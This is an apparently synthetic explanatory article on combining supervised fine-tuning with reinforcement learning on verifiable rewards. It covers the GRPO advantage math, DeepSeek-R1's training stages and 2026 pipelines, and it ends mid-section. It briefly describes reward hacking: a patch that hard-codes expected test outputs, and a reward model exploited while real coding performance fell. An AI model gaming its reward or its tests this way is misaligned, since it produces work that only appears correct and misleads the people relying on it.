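# Combining reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards with supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations

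## Demonstrations and checked answers as training signals

A large language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Developers then adapt it to tasks such as answering questions or repairing code, in a phase called post-training. Much of post-training uses two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses to imitate. In reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own responses, a program called the verifier checks each one, and training makes the responses that passed more likely. A verifier may compare a final answer with a known solution, or run unit tests, which are short programs that call a piece of code and check what it returns.

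Developers commonly use both methods on the same model. Researchers have not settled how best to combine them, or how combining them affects qualities that no program can check, such as readable code, a helpful tone or honest answers.

Bug fixing is a convenient example because both signals are available for the same task. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) assembled 22,000 training examples from a collection of programming-competition submissions. Each example contains a problem statement, a buggy program, a set of unit tests and a human programmer's fix. Suppose the program should add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, but its loop stops at n − 1. The human's patch only changes `range(1, n)` to `range(1, n + 1)`. SFT uses only the patch, as the target output, while RLVR uses only the tests, which it runs to check the model's fix.

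### Imitating the patch

Given a prompt and the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe the prompt and the text so far as a state and the next token as an action. On that description the model is a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

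$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. SFT adjusts $\theta$ to make the demonstrated response $y^*$ more probable, by minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})\Big]$$

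where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations. A token to which the model already gives probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. All tokens go into the same sum. The `+ 1` that repairs the program has no special standing there, and neither does the indentation in front of the line.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects the model most strongly on demonstrated tokens to which it assigns low probability. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every candidate token and converts the scores into probabilities. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the gradient of the loss with respect to the demonstrated token's logit is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. The gradient therefore has magnitude 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 and only 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9.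 Large corrections on improbable tokens let the model learn new things quickly, but an improbable token may carry knowledge the model lacks, or it may be a programmer's odd choice of variable name or a mistake. At the same probability, SFT corrects the model equally strongly in all three cases.

### Rewarding a patch that passes

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models. In the simplest version the verifier returns $v(x,y) = 1$ if the response is correct and 0 otherwise (*Tulu 3* used 10 in place of 1). Training then maximizes the average verdict on the policy's own responses:

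$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\big]$$

For the faulty loop, a response receives a reward of 1 if the repaired program passes every test. Each response the policy produces during training is called a rollout.

Nobody can differentiate a set of unit tests, so the gradient has to come from somewhere else. The standard solution is the policy gradient:

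$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[v(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The procedure is to sample responses, score each one with a verifier that only has to return a number, and raise the log-probability of each response in proportion to its score.

In practice, algorithms replace the raw reward with an advantage, a measure of how much better a rollout did than one should have expected. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second large network to supply the expectation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, rollout $i$ has the advantage

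$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight rollouts on the faulty loop pass in one training step, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The passing rollouts are 0.75 above the mean and the failing ones 0.25 below it, so the squared deviations add up to 1.5 and the standard deviation is √(1.5/8) = 0.433. Each passing rollout has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training therefore raises the probability of the tokens in the two passing patches and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other six.

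The division by eight follows the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Some implementations divide by seven, the usual correction for small samples, which changes the advantages to +1.62 and −0.54. The choice of convention affects the estimate, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, but it leaves the pattern intact:

| Passing rollouts (of 8) | Mean | Spread | Advantage if passing | Advantage if failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
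| 0 | 0 | 0 | none pass | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none fail |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. This is partly because the advantage is divided by the spread of the rewards, which is small when nearly all the rollouts get the same reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the extra weight this gives such groups among the method's biases.

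GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a patch passes because it repairs a loop, but also renames a variable for no reason, training reinforces the renaming as much as the repair. However, GRPO limits the size of each step. Under the default setting that *DAPO* (2025) reports for most algorithms, a positive advantage no longer contributes to a token's update once the token's probability has risen by 20 percent.

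In the top and bottom rows of the table, where all eight rollouts fail or all eight pass, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the verifier's verdicts contribute nothing to the update. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the spread to avoid dividing zero by zero.) *DAPO*, which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, found that the share of prompts with only correct rollouts kept growing during training, so fewer and fewer prompts in each batch affected the update. Its system samples extra prompts and discards those with accuracy 0 or 1. This fills the batch with prompts that affect the update, but it also discards the bugs that the model cannot fix at all, where a human's patch would presumably add the most.

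### Supervised fine-tuning written as a policy gradient

The two methods look unrelated, yet a few lines of algebra turn the SFT gradient into a policy gradient with a peculiar reward. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, built a training method on this identity. Fix one prompt $x$ with one demonstration $y^*$. SFT moves the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$. Write that as a sum over all possible responses, with an indicator $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ that equals 1 for the demonstration and 0 for everything else. Then multiply and divide by the policy's probability:

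$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \sum_y \mathbf{1}[y=y^*]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$$= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$$= \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The last line has the form of the RLVR gradient, with $v(x,y)$ replaced by a reward divided by the probability that the policy would generate the demonstration on its own. The reward is 1 if the response reproduces the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. *GFT* (2026) describes SFT, viewed this way, as a degenerate case of reinforcement learning because the reward is so sparse.

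Suppose the repaired program runs to 100 tokens and the model gives each of them probability 0.9. The probability of the whole program is then 0.9 to the power 100, or about 1 in 38,000. Reinforcement learning with a plain exact-match reward would produce about one success in 38,000 rollouts, so the average push towards the human's program would be tiny. SFT divides by that probability, which multiplies the push by 38,000 and restores it to full strength. A demonstration that the model would almost never have produced therefore counts as much as one it produces all the time.

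Wu and colleagues argue that this weighting produces excessively large gradients and makes SFT overfit to rare examples. Their correction, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability. They tested it by training on 100,000 problems from NuminaMath-CoT, a public mathematics collection whose worked solutions a language model had rewritten step by step. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 21.3 percent on five mathematics benchmarks before fine-tuning, 23.6 percent after ordinary SFT and 37.2 percent after dynamic fine-tuning.

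That is a big improvement, but the explanation needs some care. The factor of 38,000 appears only inside the average, where the 1-in-38,000 chance of sampling the demonstration cancels it. SFT never multiplies anything by 38,000, and the push on a token's logit, $p - 1$ in the notation of Li and colleagues, never exceeds 1 in size. The identity therefore seems better read as describing relative emphasis, with SFT giving much more weight than reinforcement learning to text that is improbable under the model.

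Whether that emphasis does harm depends on how much the model already knows. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual loss, $-\log p$, with the loss $-p$, which amounts to the same correction as dynamic fine-tuning. Under $-p$ the push on a token is $p(1-p)$, so a token with probability 0.01 receives about a hundredth of the push it receives under the usual loss. On mathematics, again with NuminaMath solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the training text an average probability of 0.81 before any fine-tuning, and it scored 36.5 percent after training with $-p$, compared with 22.7 percent with the usual loss. The usual loss did better on program-generated puzzles in which the model has to read words drawn in patterns of characters, where the average probability was about 0.01. Forcing a model to copy every improbable token does some harm if it already handles the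 task well, but a model new to the task has little else to learn from.

The identity also shows that SFT lacks a baseline. Nothing is subtracted from the reward, so a demonstration keeps a coefficient of 1 however good the model becomes. In GRPO, a success counts for less as successes become more common. The advantage of a passing rollout falls from +2.65 when one rollout in eight passes to +0.38 when seven in eight pass. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes subtracting the model's current probability of success from the SFT reward. *DeepSeekMath* describes each training method by its source of text and the coefficient on the gradient of that text's log-probability. SFT uses demonstrations with a coefficient that is always 1, while GRPO uses the model's own text with a coefficient that can be negative. A mixed-policy method, which uses demonstrations and rollouts within one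 training stage, has to choose the source and the coefficient for each kind of text.

### The KL penalty

Training on demonstrations first and then applying reinforcement learning became standard with InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented in 2022. Its reward came from human preferences, not a verifier. People ranked the model's responses, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings.

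A reward model makes mistakes, and a policy that trains hard against it will end up exploiting them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for adding a KL penalty, a term that charges the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often the model as SFT left it. *Tulu 3* carried the term over into RLVR:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

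KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, divide the policy's probability for a response by the reference model's, take the logarithm, and average this log-ratio over the policy's own responses. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favors text that is unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty. If the policy writes a token with probability 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.01, the log-ratio is 3.9. At $\beta = 0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty for that token is 0.16, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

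Use of the penalty varies a lot. PPO traditionally subtracts it from the reward, while GRPO adds it directly to the loss, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) warns that such choices can affect training stability and how well the result generalizes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports using a coefficient of only 0.001 and replacing the reference model every 400 steps. *DAPO* dropped the penalty altogether, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, however, lowering the coefficient $\beta$ let the model drift further and usually reduced its average score over a broad set of benchmarks, although in one set of runs the model that had drifted furthest scored best.

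When the reference model was trained on human demonstrations, the penalty already combines the two signals, because it keeps the policy close to a model that imitates people. Damani and colleagues also observe this, and add that the penalty is generally a weak way to keep responses structurally similar to human work. The penalty discourages the policy from dropping the reference model's errors as well as its style.

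### Other people's text and the model's own

Plain RLVR is on-policy, meaning that the data come from the model being trained, while SFT is off-policy, with data from a human or another model. According to Zhao and colleagues, the distinction matters because it determines which situations the model trains on. Off-policy text can show the model a repair that it would not yet produce by itself. On-policy training improves the model in the situations it actually gets into, but it can only build on what the model already writes occasionally.

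Imitation is prone to compounding errors. During SFT, the model predicts each token of the patch from the earlier tokens of a flawless demonstration, but in use it predicts from its own earlier tokens. If it has a 1 percent chance of making an error at each token, it has about a 63 percent chance of making at least one over 100 tokens. After the first error, it has to continue a half-written program unlike any in its training data, which makes further errors more likely. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem back to research on imitation learning from 2010. RLVR is less exposed to it because a rollout that goes wrong, recovers and passes the tests earns the full reward, which makes the recovery more likely next time.

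One experiment in *DeepSeekMath* comes close to isolating the effect of fresh data. It compared two ways of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on model-written solutions, keeping only those with correct final answers. One version sampled all its solutions from the model as it stood after SFT, and the other sampled them from the current model throughout training. On two mathematics benchmarks, both versions did about equally well at first, but the one with fresh samples later pulled clearly ahead. GRPO did better still, which *DeepSeekMath* attributes to GRPO's graded rewards and penalties for poor answers. This comparison is less clean because the GRPO runs used a learned reward model, while the others used a rule. The experiment did not test human demonstrations, which differ from the model's own solutions in more than when they were written.

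### What each signal leaves out

A verifier's reward does not depend on how a response reached its result. In the running example, a one-line patch, a program that replaces the loop with n(n + 1)/2, and a complete rewrite with new names all pass the tests and receive a reward of 1, though a programmer reviewing a colleague's code would usually want the one-line patch. If all eight rollouts in a group pass, every advantage is zero, and training does nothing to favor the tidy ones over the messy ones. Damani and colleagues found that models trained with RLVR alone tend to rewrite whole functions.

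The tests may also be incomplete. A program that looks up the expected output for each tested value of n would pass too. Earning the reward this way, without doing the intended task, is called reward hacking. Many tasks have no verifier. For example, DeepSeek-R1's developers left mathematical proofs out of their reinforcement-learning data because it is hard to determine automatically whether a proof is correct.

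SFT, by contrast, never runs the tests, so it would teach a wrong patch just as strongly as a correct one. The loss also doesn't reflect how much a deviation from the demonstration matters. Favoring `n + 2` where the human wrote `n + 1` breaks the program, while favoring `total` where the human wrote `result` does not. Yet if the model gives the human's token the same probability in both places, both add the same amount to the loss. Training also lowers the probability of equally good repairs that the human didn't write, along with the bad ones.

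A demonstration carries more information than a verdict, which is a single bit, pass or fail. A patch of 100 tokens shows how much a person thought needed changing, what they named things and where they stopped. These properties are non-verifiable, meaning that no available program can check them. The demonstration shows them without anyone having to write them down as rules, but it doesn't show which of its features matter.

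### Who writes the demonstrations

Demonstrations often don't show how a person would do the job, although everything above assumes they do. People wrote the fixes in the bug-fixing data and the online forum stories that Damani and colleagues use in another experiment, but human-edited demonstrations start as model output that people revise. For a small early part of the DeepSeek-R1 training data, annotators rewrote a model's reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote further examples to match, and people checked the results.

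In most published experiments, the demonstrations are written by a stronger model or an earlier version of the same model, and researchers usually keep only the solutions with correct answers. Jiang and colleagues surveyed applications from 2023 to 2025 and found researchers moving from labels obtained through commercial models' interfaces to data they generate with openly available models.

A model that imitates another model's patches picks up that model's style, so a gain in readability or tone from such data is weak evidence of what human patches would do. Accuracy results may not carry over either, because model-written solutions normally include a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text before the final answer, and people seldom write one down. Damani and colleagues had bug fixes that contained only finished code. SFT on these would have given the model no examples of reasoning to imitate,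 so they skipped it for that task and began reinforcement learning directly from a general-purpose instruction-following model.

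## Demonstrations first, then reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also skipped SFT, on a much larger scale, when it trained R1-Zero from a model with no post-training. R1-Zero learned to solve hard mathematics problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read. For DeepSeek-R1, the model intended for users, the company brought demonstrations back and alternated two rounds of SFT with two of reinforcement learning, starting with SFT. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the training at every stage and reports benchmark scores for the intermediate models. Developers have since rearranged the pipeline, but those scores still make R1 a good case for studying what each stage contributes.

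### R1-Zero: no SFT stage

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. A short template specified one pair of tags for its reasoning and another for its answer. The model received equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for using the tags. At each of 10,400 training steps, it wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and GRPO compared the 16 responses to each question with one another.

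DeepSeek left out demonstrations because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent. Responses grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

R1-Zero still learned partly by imitation. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base's training data included a lot of reasoning about mathematics and code, and that some web pages in it contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. It credits this exposure with enabling the model to generate plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then pick out. R1-Zero is therefore evidence about training without an SFT stage, but not about training without any examples.

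R1-Zero was weak in areas its rewards did not cover. It sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one reasoning trace, and after the trace it gave only the final answer, with no explanation for the reader. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives confusing, mixed-language reasoning the same reward as a clear derivation. R1-Zero also did poorly at writing and open-ended questions, for which it had received no rewards.

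### The cold start

DeepSeek's remedy was to fine-tune V3-Base on a few thousand demonstrations before any reinforcement learning, a step it calls the cold start. The reasons were mostly commercial. DeepSeek says users find a response more engaging when the reasoning reads like a person thinking in the first person. It also warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

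For the raw material, R1-Zero generated several solutions to each of several thousand questions, and programs discarded those with wrong answers, repetition or mixed languages. Annotators then rewrote solutions in a conversational style, and a language model did the same, following their examples. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, also translated traces into the language of the question and wrote the short solution that R1-Zero had left out.

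People therefore shaped how the demonstrations presented mathematics that R1-Zero had generated. DeepSeek doesn't state how many traces the annotators rewrote themselves. The cold start is evidence that a little human editing can change how a model presents its reasoning, but it doesn't test learning from solutions that people devised.

### A reward for staying in one language

The next stage returned to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and added a language-consistency reward:

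$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the reasoning trace in the target language}}{\text{all words of the reasoning trace}}$$

DeepSeek added this fraction to the other rewards. Its effect depends on the rest of the group, because GRPO uses only the differences between rollouts. Suppose all eight rollouts on a question are correct, four of them entirely in English and four with a tenth of their words in Chinese. The accuracy rewards cancel out, the language rewards are 1.0 and 0.9, and dividing by the spread of 0.05 gives advantages of +1 and −1. A small lapse in language then counts as much as correctness does in a group where half the answers are wrong. If instead the four mixed-language rollouts are correct and the four English ones are wrong, the totals are 1.9 and 1.0, and training favors the mixed-language rollouts. The language reward therefore mainly affects questions that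 the model already answers reliably.

To find out how much the language-consistency reward hurt performance, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, language consistency held steady, mathematics scores stayed about the same, and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek kept the reward because it made the output easier to read.

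The 7-billion-parameter model had used the same cold-start data as R1, in which every trace was supposed to keep to one language, but this did not prevent the drift. Reinforcement learning weakened the behavior SFT had shown the model unless that behavior had its own reward. The evidence is one comparison on a fairly small model. Language is also an unusually easy aspect of style to reward because a program can check it by counting words, which would not work for tact or clarity.

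### SFT on the model's own verified answers

DeepSeek next used the checkpoint, or saved model, from the reinforcement learning stage to generate demonstrations. The model wrote several responses to each of a large set of reasoning questions, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, a procedure known as rejection sampling. When no simple rule could check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference solution. DeepSeek also discarded responses with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This process produced about 600,000 demonstrations.

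Another 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, along with some software engineering. DeepSeek reused many of them from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data. For some tasks, it prompted DeepSeek-V3 to write a reasoning trace before the answer, and human annotators checked the output for accuracy. DeepSeek says it used human annotation to create supervised data for tasks without a reliable reward, but it doesn't say how many responses people wrote.

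The general examples make up 22 percent of the set but only about 6 percent of its tokens, because they are short. They average 1,420 tokens, while the mathematics examples average 6,094. If the SFT loss weights every token equally, reasoning dominates this stage even more than it dominates the example count.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on the combined data for two or three epochs, rather than continuing from the checkpoint that had generated the reasoning examples. The new model therefore acquired the abilities gained in reinforcement learning only by training on text. The reasoning examples were technically off-policy, although both models had started from the same weights.

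### Verifiers and reward models together

The last stage combined the reward types over 1,700 steps. Verifiers scored answers to the reasoning questions, as before. For general requests, DeepSeek used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It trained the helpfulness model on DeepSeek-V3's judgments of 66,000 pairs of responses, so that reward reflected a language model's preferences and only indirectly a person's.

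DeepSeek used the preference rewards only for the final 400 steps. In an earlier experiment with the helpfulness reward model, the reward had kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming-competition site, fell. This is reward hacking, and DeepSeek dealt with it by stopping early. It could train against verifiers for thousands of steps but could safely use the reward model only for a short time.

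### What each stage changed

DeepSeek tested the model after every stage and labeled the intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. IF-Eval measures whether a response follows formatting instructions. AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard use a GPT-4 model to compare responses. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and Aider-Polyglot tests code editing.

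| Benchmark | R1-Zero (RL only) | Dev1 (cold-start SFT) | Dev2 (reasoning RL) | Dev3 (SFT on 800,000) | R1 (final RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
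| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

Dev1 and R1-Zero were both trained from V3-Base, Dev1 on a few thousand demonstrations and R1-Zero through a long run of reinforcement learning. Dev1's lower AIME score (59.0 percent, against 77.9 for R1-Zero) is therefore not a sign that SFT damaged a skill the model already had. R1-Zero started at 15.6 percent, so Dev1 achieved about 70 percent of R1-Zero's gain with only those few thousand demonstrations. The cold start also led to much better scores on format and preference tests. However, R1-Zero had to be trained first because it generated the traces. DeepSeek used 101,000 GPU-hours to train R1-Zero and 41,000 to train R1.

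The step from Dev1 to Dev2 is the cleanest comparison in the table because training continued from the same weights. AIME rose by 15 points and Aider-Polyglot by almost 19. IF-Eval hardly changed, AlpacaEval gained 5.7 points, and ArenaHard lost 3.8. Reinforcement learning on reasoning seems to have improved reasoning and preserved most of the cold start's other benefits. The language reward was active at the same time, so the scores reflect both changes.

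Training for Dev3 restarted from the base model's weights. Dev3 still scored 78.1 on AIME, which is good evidence that training on verified solutions can transfer reasoning skill from one model to another. DeepSeek attributes the higher AlpacaEval and Aider-Polyglot scores to the general and software-engineering examples. That sounds right, although the amount of data had also grown more than a hundredfold since the cold start.

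The final stage produced the biggest jump in preference scores, from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval. The reward models probably caused it, since the earlier round of reasoning rewards had done little to improve that score, but DeepSeek did not run the stage without them. A language model judges both preference benchmarks, and another language model labeled the data for the helpfulness reward using ArenaHard's prompt format, so some of the gain may come from R1 learning to produce answers that such judges rate highly. Human voters on the comparison site Chatbot Arena did put R1 in joint first place in January 2025, after an adjustment for style, but they rated only the finished model.

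DeepSeek never removed a stage, repeated a run or varied the size of the cold start, so its table is a record of development and not a controlled experiment. It also can't show how much SFT should come before reinforcement learning. Small differences deserve little weight because AIME has only 30 questions, so the last 1.7 points amount to half a question. R1 never regained R1-Zero's scores on GPQA or CNMO, a larger difference that is harder to dismiss. Perhaps making the reasoning readable hurts performance on the hardest problems, but testing that would take runs that differ only in readability.

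### How pipelines of 2026 arrange the stages

Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, still use the plain order. They trained a 12-billion-parameter coding model from the software company JetBrains with SFT and then RLVR, with no KL penalty. One version reasons before answering and the other answers directly. RLVR continued from the SFT weights, so the scores before and after it are easier to interpret than most of DeepSeek's. In the reasoning version, AIME accuracy rose from 20.0 to 58.4 percent, while the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell from 75.1 to 69.9. In the direct version, AIME accuracy rose from 29.9 to 41.7 percent, but the win rate against an older model in JetBrains' own tests rose only from 66.7 to 68.1 percent. As with R1, training on checkable tasks improved mathematics far more than preference.

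The direct version also lost some of what it had learned from SFT. Its rate of harmful responses on the safety benchmark HarmBench rose from 8.4 to 23.1 percent. The simplest explanation may be that the reinforcement-learning data had no safety category, so the model wasn't rewarded for continuing to refuse. Kojic and colleagues instead liken the increase to the known tendency of preference training to make models refuse less, but their pipeline had no preference training.

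The direct version also started to reason out loud in its answers, so JetBrains reduced the reward for correct responses that contained words such as "wait" and "hmm". This was similar to how DeepSeek had dealt with mixed languages. Late in training, mathematics responses contained 0.6 such words on average, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty.

Larger developers have changed the end of the pipeline more than the beginning. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each domain, still with fine-tuning first and GRPO second. It then dropped the mixed reinforcement-learning stage, the counterpart of R1's final stage, and combined the specialists through on-policy distillation. In this method the model being trained, the student, writes the rollouts, and a specialist acts as teacher by assigning its own probability to every token. In the form NVIDIA uses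 in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), leaving aside corrections for slightly outdated rollouts, the advantage of token $y_t$ after the text $s_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

If the student gives a token probability 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +1.10. If the teacher gives it 0.02 instead, the advantage is −2.30. Like SFT, this method provides a separate signal for each token, but it is on-policy, so training also covers the student's own mistakes.

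NVIDIA kept the general round of RLVR. Its 550-billion-parameter model went through two stages of SFT, then RLVR on a wide mixture of tasks, and finally distillation from more than ten specialized teachers. NVIDIA says it added distillation because the mixture had so many kinds of task that each contributed too few examples to a training batch. It also used demonstrations again late in the process. The software engineering teacher had its own round of SFT before reinforcement learning, and for office work NVIDIA briefly fine-tuned the student on a stronger model's complete attempts.

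*IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a model for command-line work. The student model went directly from its second SFT stage to distillation from four experts. The experts were trained with reinforcement learning, so the student benefited from it indirectly, through distillation. IQuest Research then merged the weights of several models into the final one.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, rearranges the usual order most thoroughly. Its largest model has 375 billion parameters, and its developers put reinforcement learning first. They trained five experts for areas such as search and scientific reasoning, merged their weights, looked for remaining weaknesses and corrected those with a final round of SFT. That round used 330 billion tokens and took 8.6 of the 13.3 days of post-training. The experts all started from a model already trained on demonstrations,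 including instruction-following data and records of agents at work, in the same chat format the finished model uses. The usual order therefore partly survives, because developers now put demonstrations into the stage before post-training.

### Who wrote the demonstrations

Models wrote most of the responses in these pipelines. NVIDIA gives the most detailed account. DeepSeek-V3.2 and a variant of it solved the mathematics problems, 3.7 million samples in all, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote the reasoning for competitive programming. GLM-5 wrote the chat responses and also played the user in longer conversations. *K2-Horizon* reports generating about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pre-training alone, and IQuest Research describes synthesized tasks and recordings of agents carrying them out.

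Humans more often supply the prompts than the answers. The chat data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* begin with prompts from collections of real conversations, and the software data begin with real problem reports from GitHub. The custom data in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) similarly combine human-written prompts with synthetic instructions from stronger models. One exception in NVIDIA's data is chip design, where the target answers are designs from open-source repositories, presumably written mostly by engineers, and models wrote the matching specifications.

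Developers don't always know whose writing their model is learning to imitate. Kojic and colleagues mention synthetic data but don't say what share of their demonstrations people wrote. In early runs, their model introduced itself as an assistant from Google, although they had used no Google model to generate data. They fixed this by adding a small set of dialogues in which the model gives its correct name, repeated three times in the training mix.

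Some smaller research projects do use human demonstrations. *KnowGPO* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 8,100 records of multi-step searches that combined human demonstrations with model-assisted annotation. After SFT, the model used the required format for its search tools more than 98.5 percent of the time. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on 649 questions, chosen so that the fine-tuned model had a 40 to 60 percent chance of at least one correct answer in five attempts. Because every run started from the same mixture of data, it is impossible to tell how much the human demonstrations contributed.

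## How much demonstration training to do before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek never varied the size of R1's cold start, but several research groups have since started reinforcement learning from checkpoints trained with different amounts of SFT. Their advice seems contradictory. One group recommends continuing SFT until it stops helping, others recommend stopping well before that, and one reports good results from eight demonstrations that are all wrong.

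### Frequent successes and varied attempts

SFT helps reinforcement learning by making correct rollouts common enough to learn from. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, all eight rollouts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^8$. That happens in 92 percent of groups at $p = 0.01$ but in only 17 percent at $p = 0.2$. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) calculates that below about $p = 0.083$, more than half of the groups of eight are all correct or all wrong, so they contribute nothing to a GRPO update.

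The average success rate doesn't show how the successes are spread across problems, though. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half of the time. Both score 50 percent with one attempt per problem. With eight attempts, the first model still solves 50 percent, and the second solves 99.6 percent. GRPO can't improve the first model because the responses in each of its groups are either all correct or all incorrect. Researchers measure this difference with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

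Prolonged SFT pushes a model towards solving a given problem on either almost every attempt or almost none. The loss keeps falling as long as the model can put more probability on the exact wording of the demonstrations, even if it can already solve the problems. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter model after 2 and after 32 passes (epochs) through the same mathematics demonstrations. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose only from 15.2 to 15.8 percent, while the margin between pass@k and pass@1 shrank from 15.3 to 11.2 points. Entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, fell from 0.184 to 0.024. Reinforcement learning then improved the 32-epoch model much less than the 2-epoch one.

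### Higher SFT scores, worse final models

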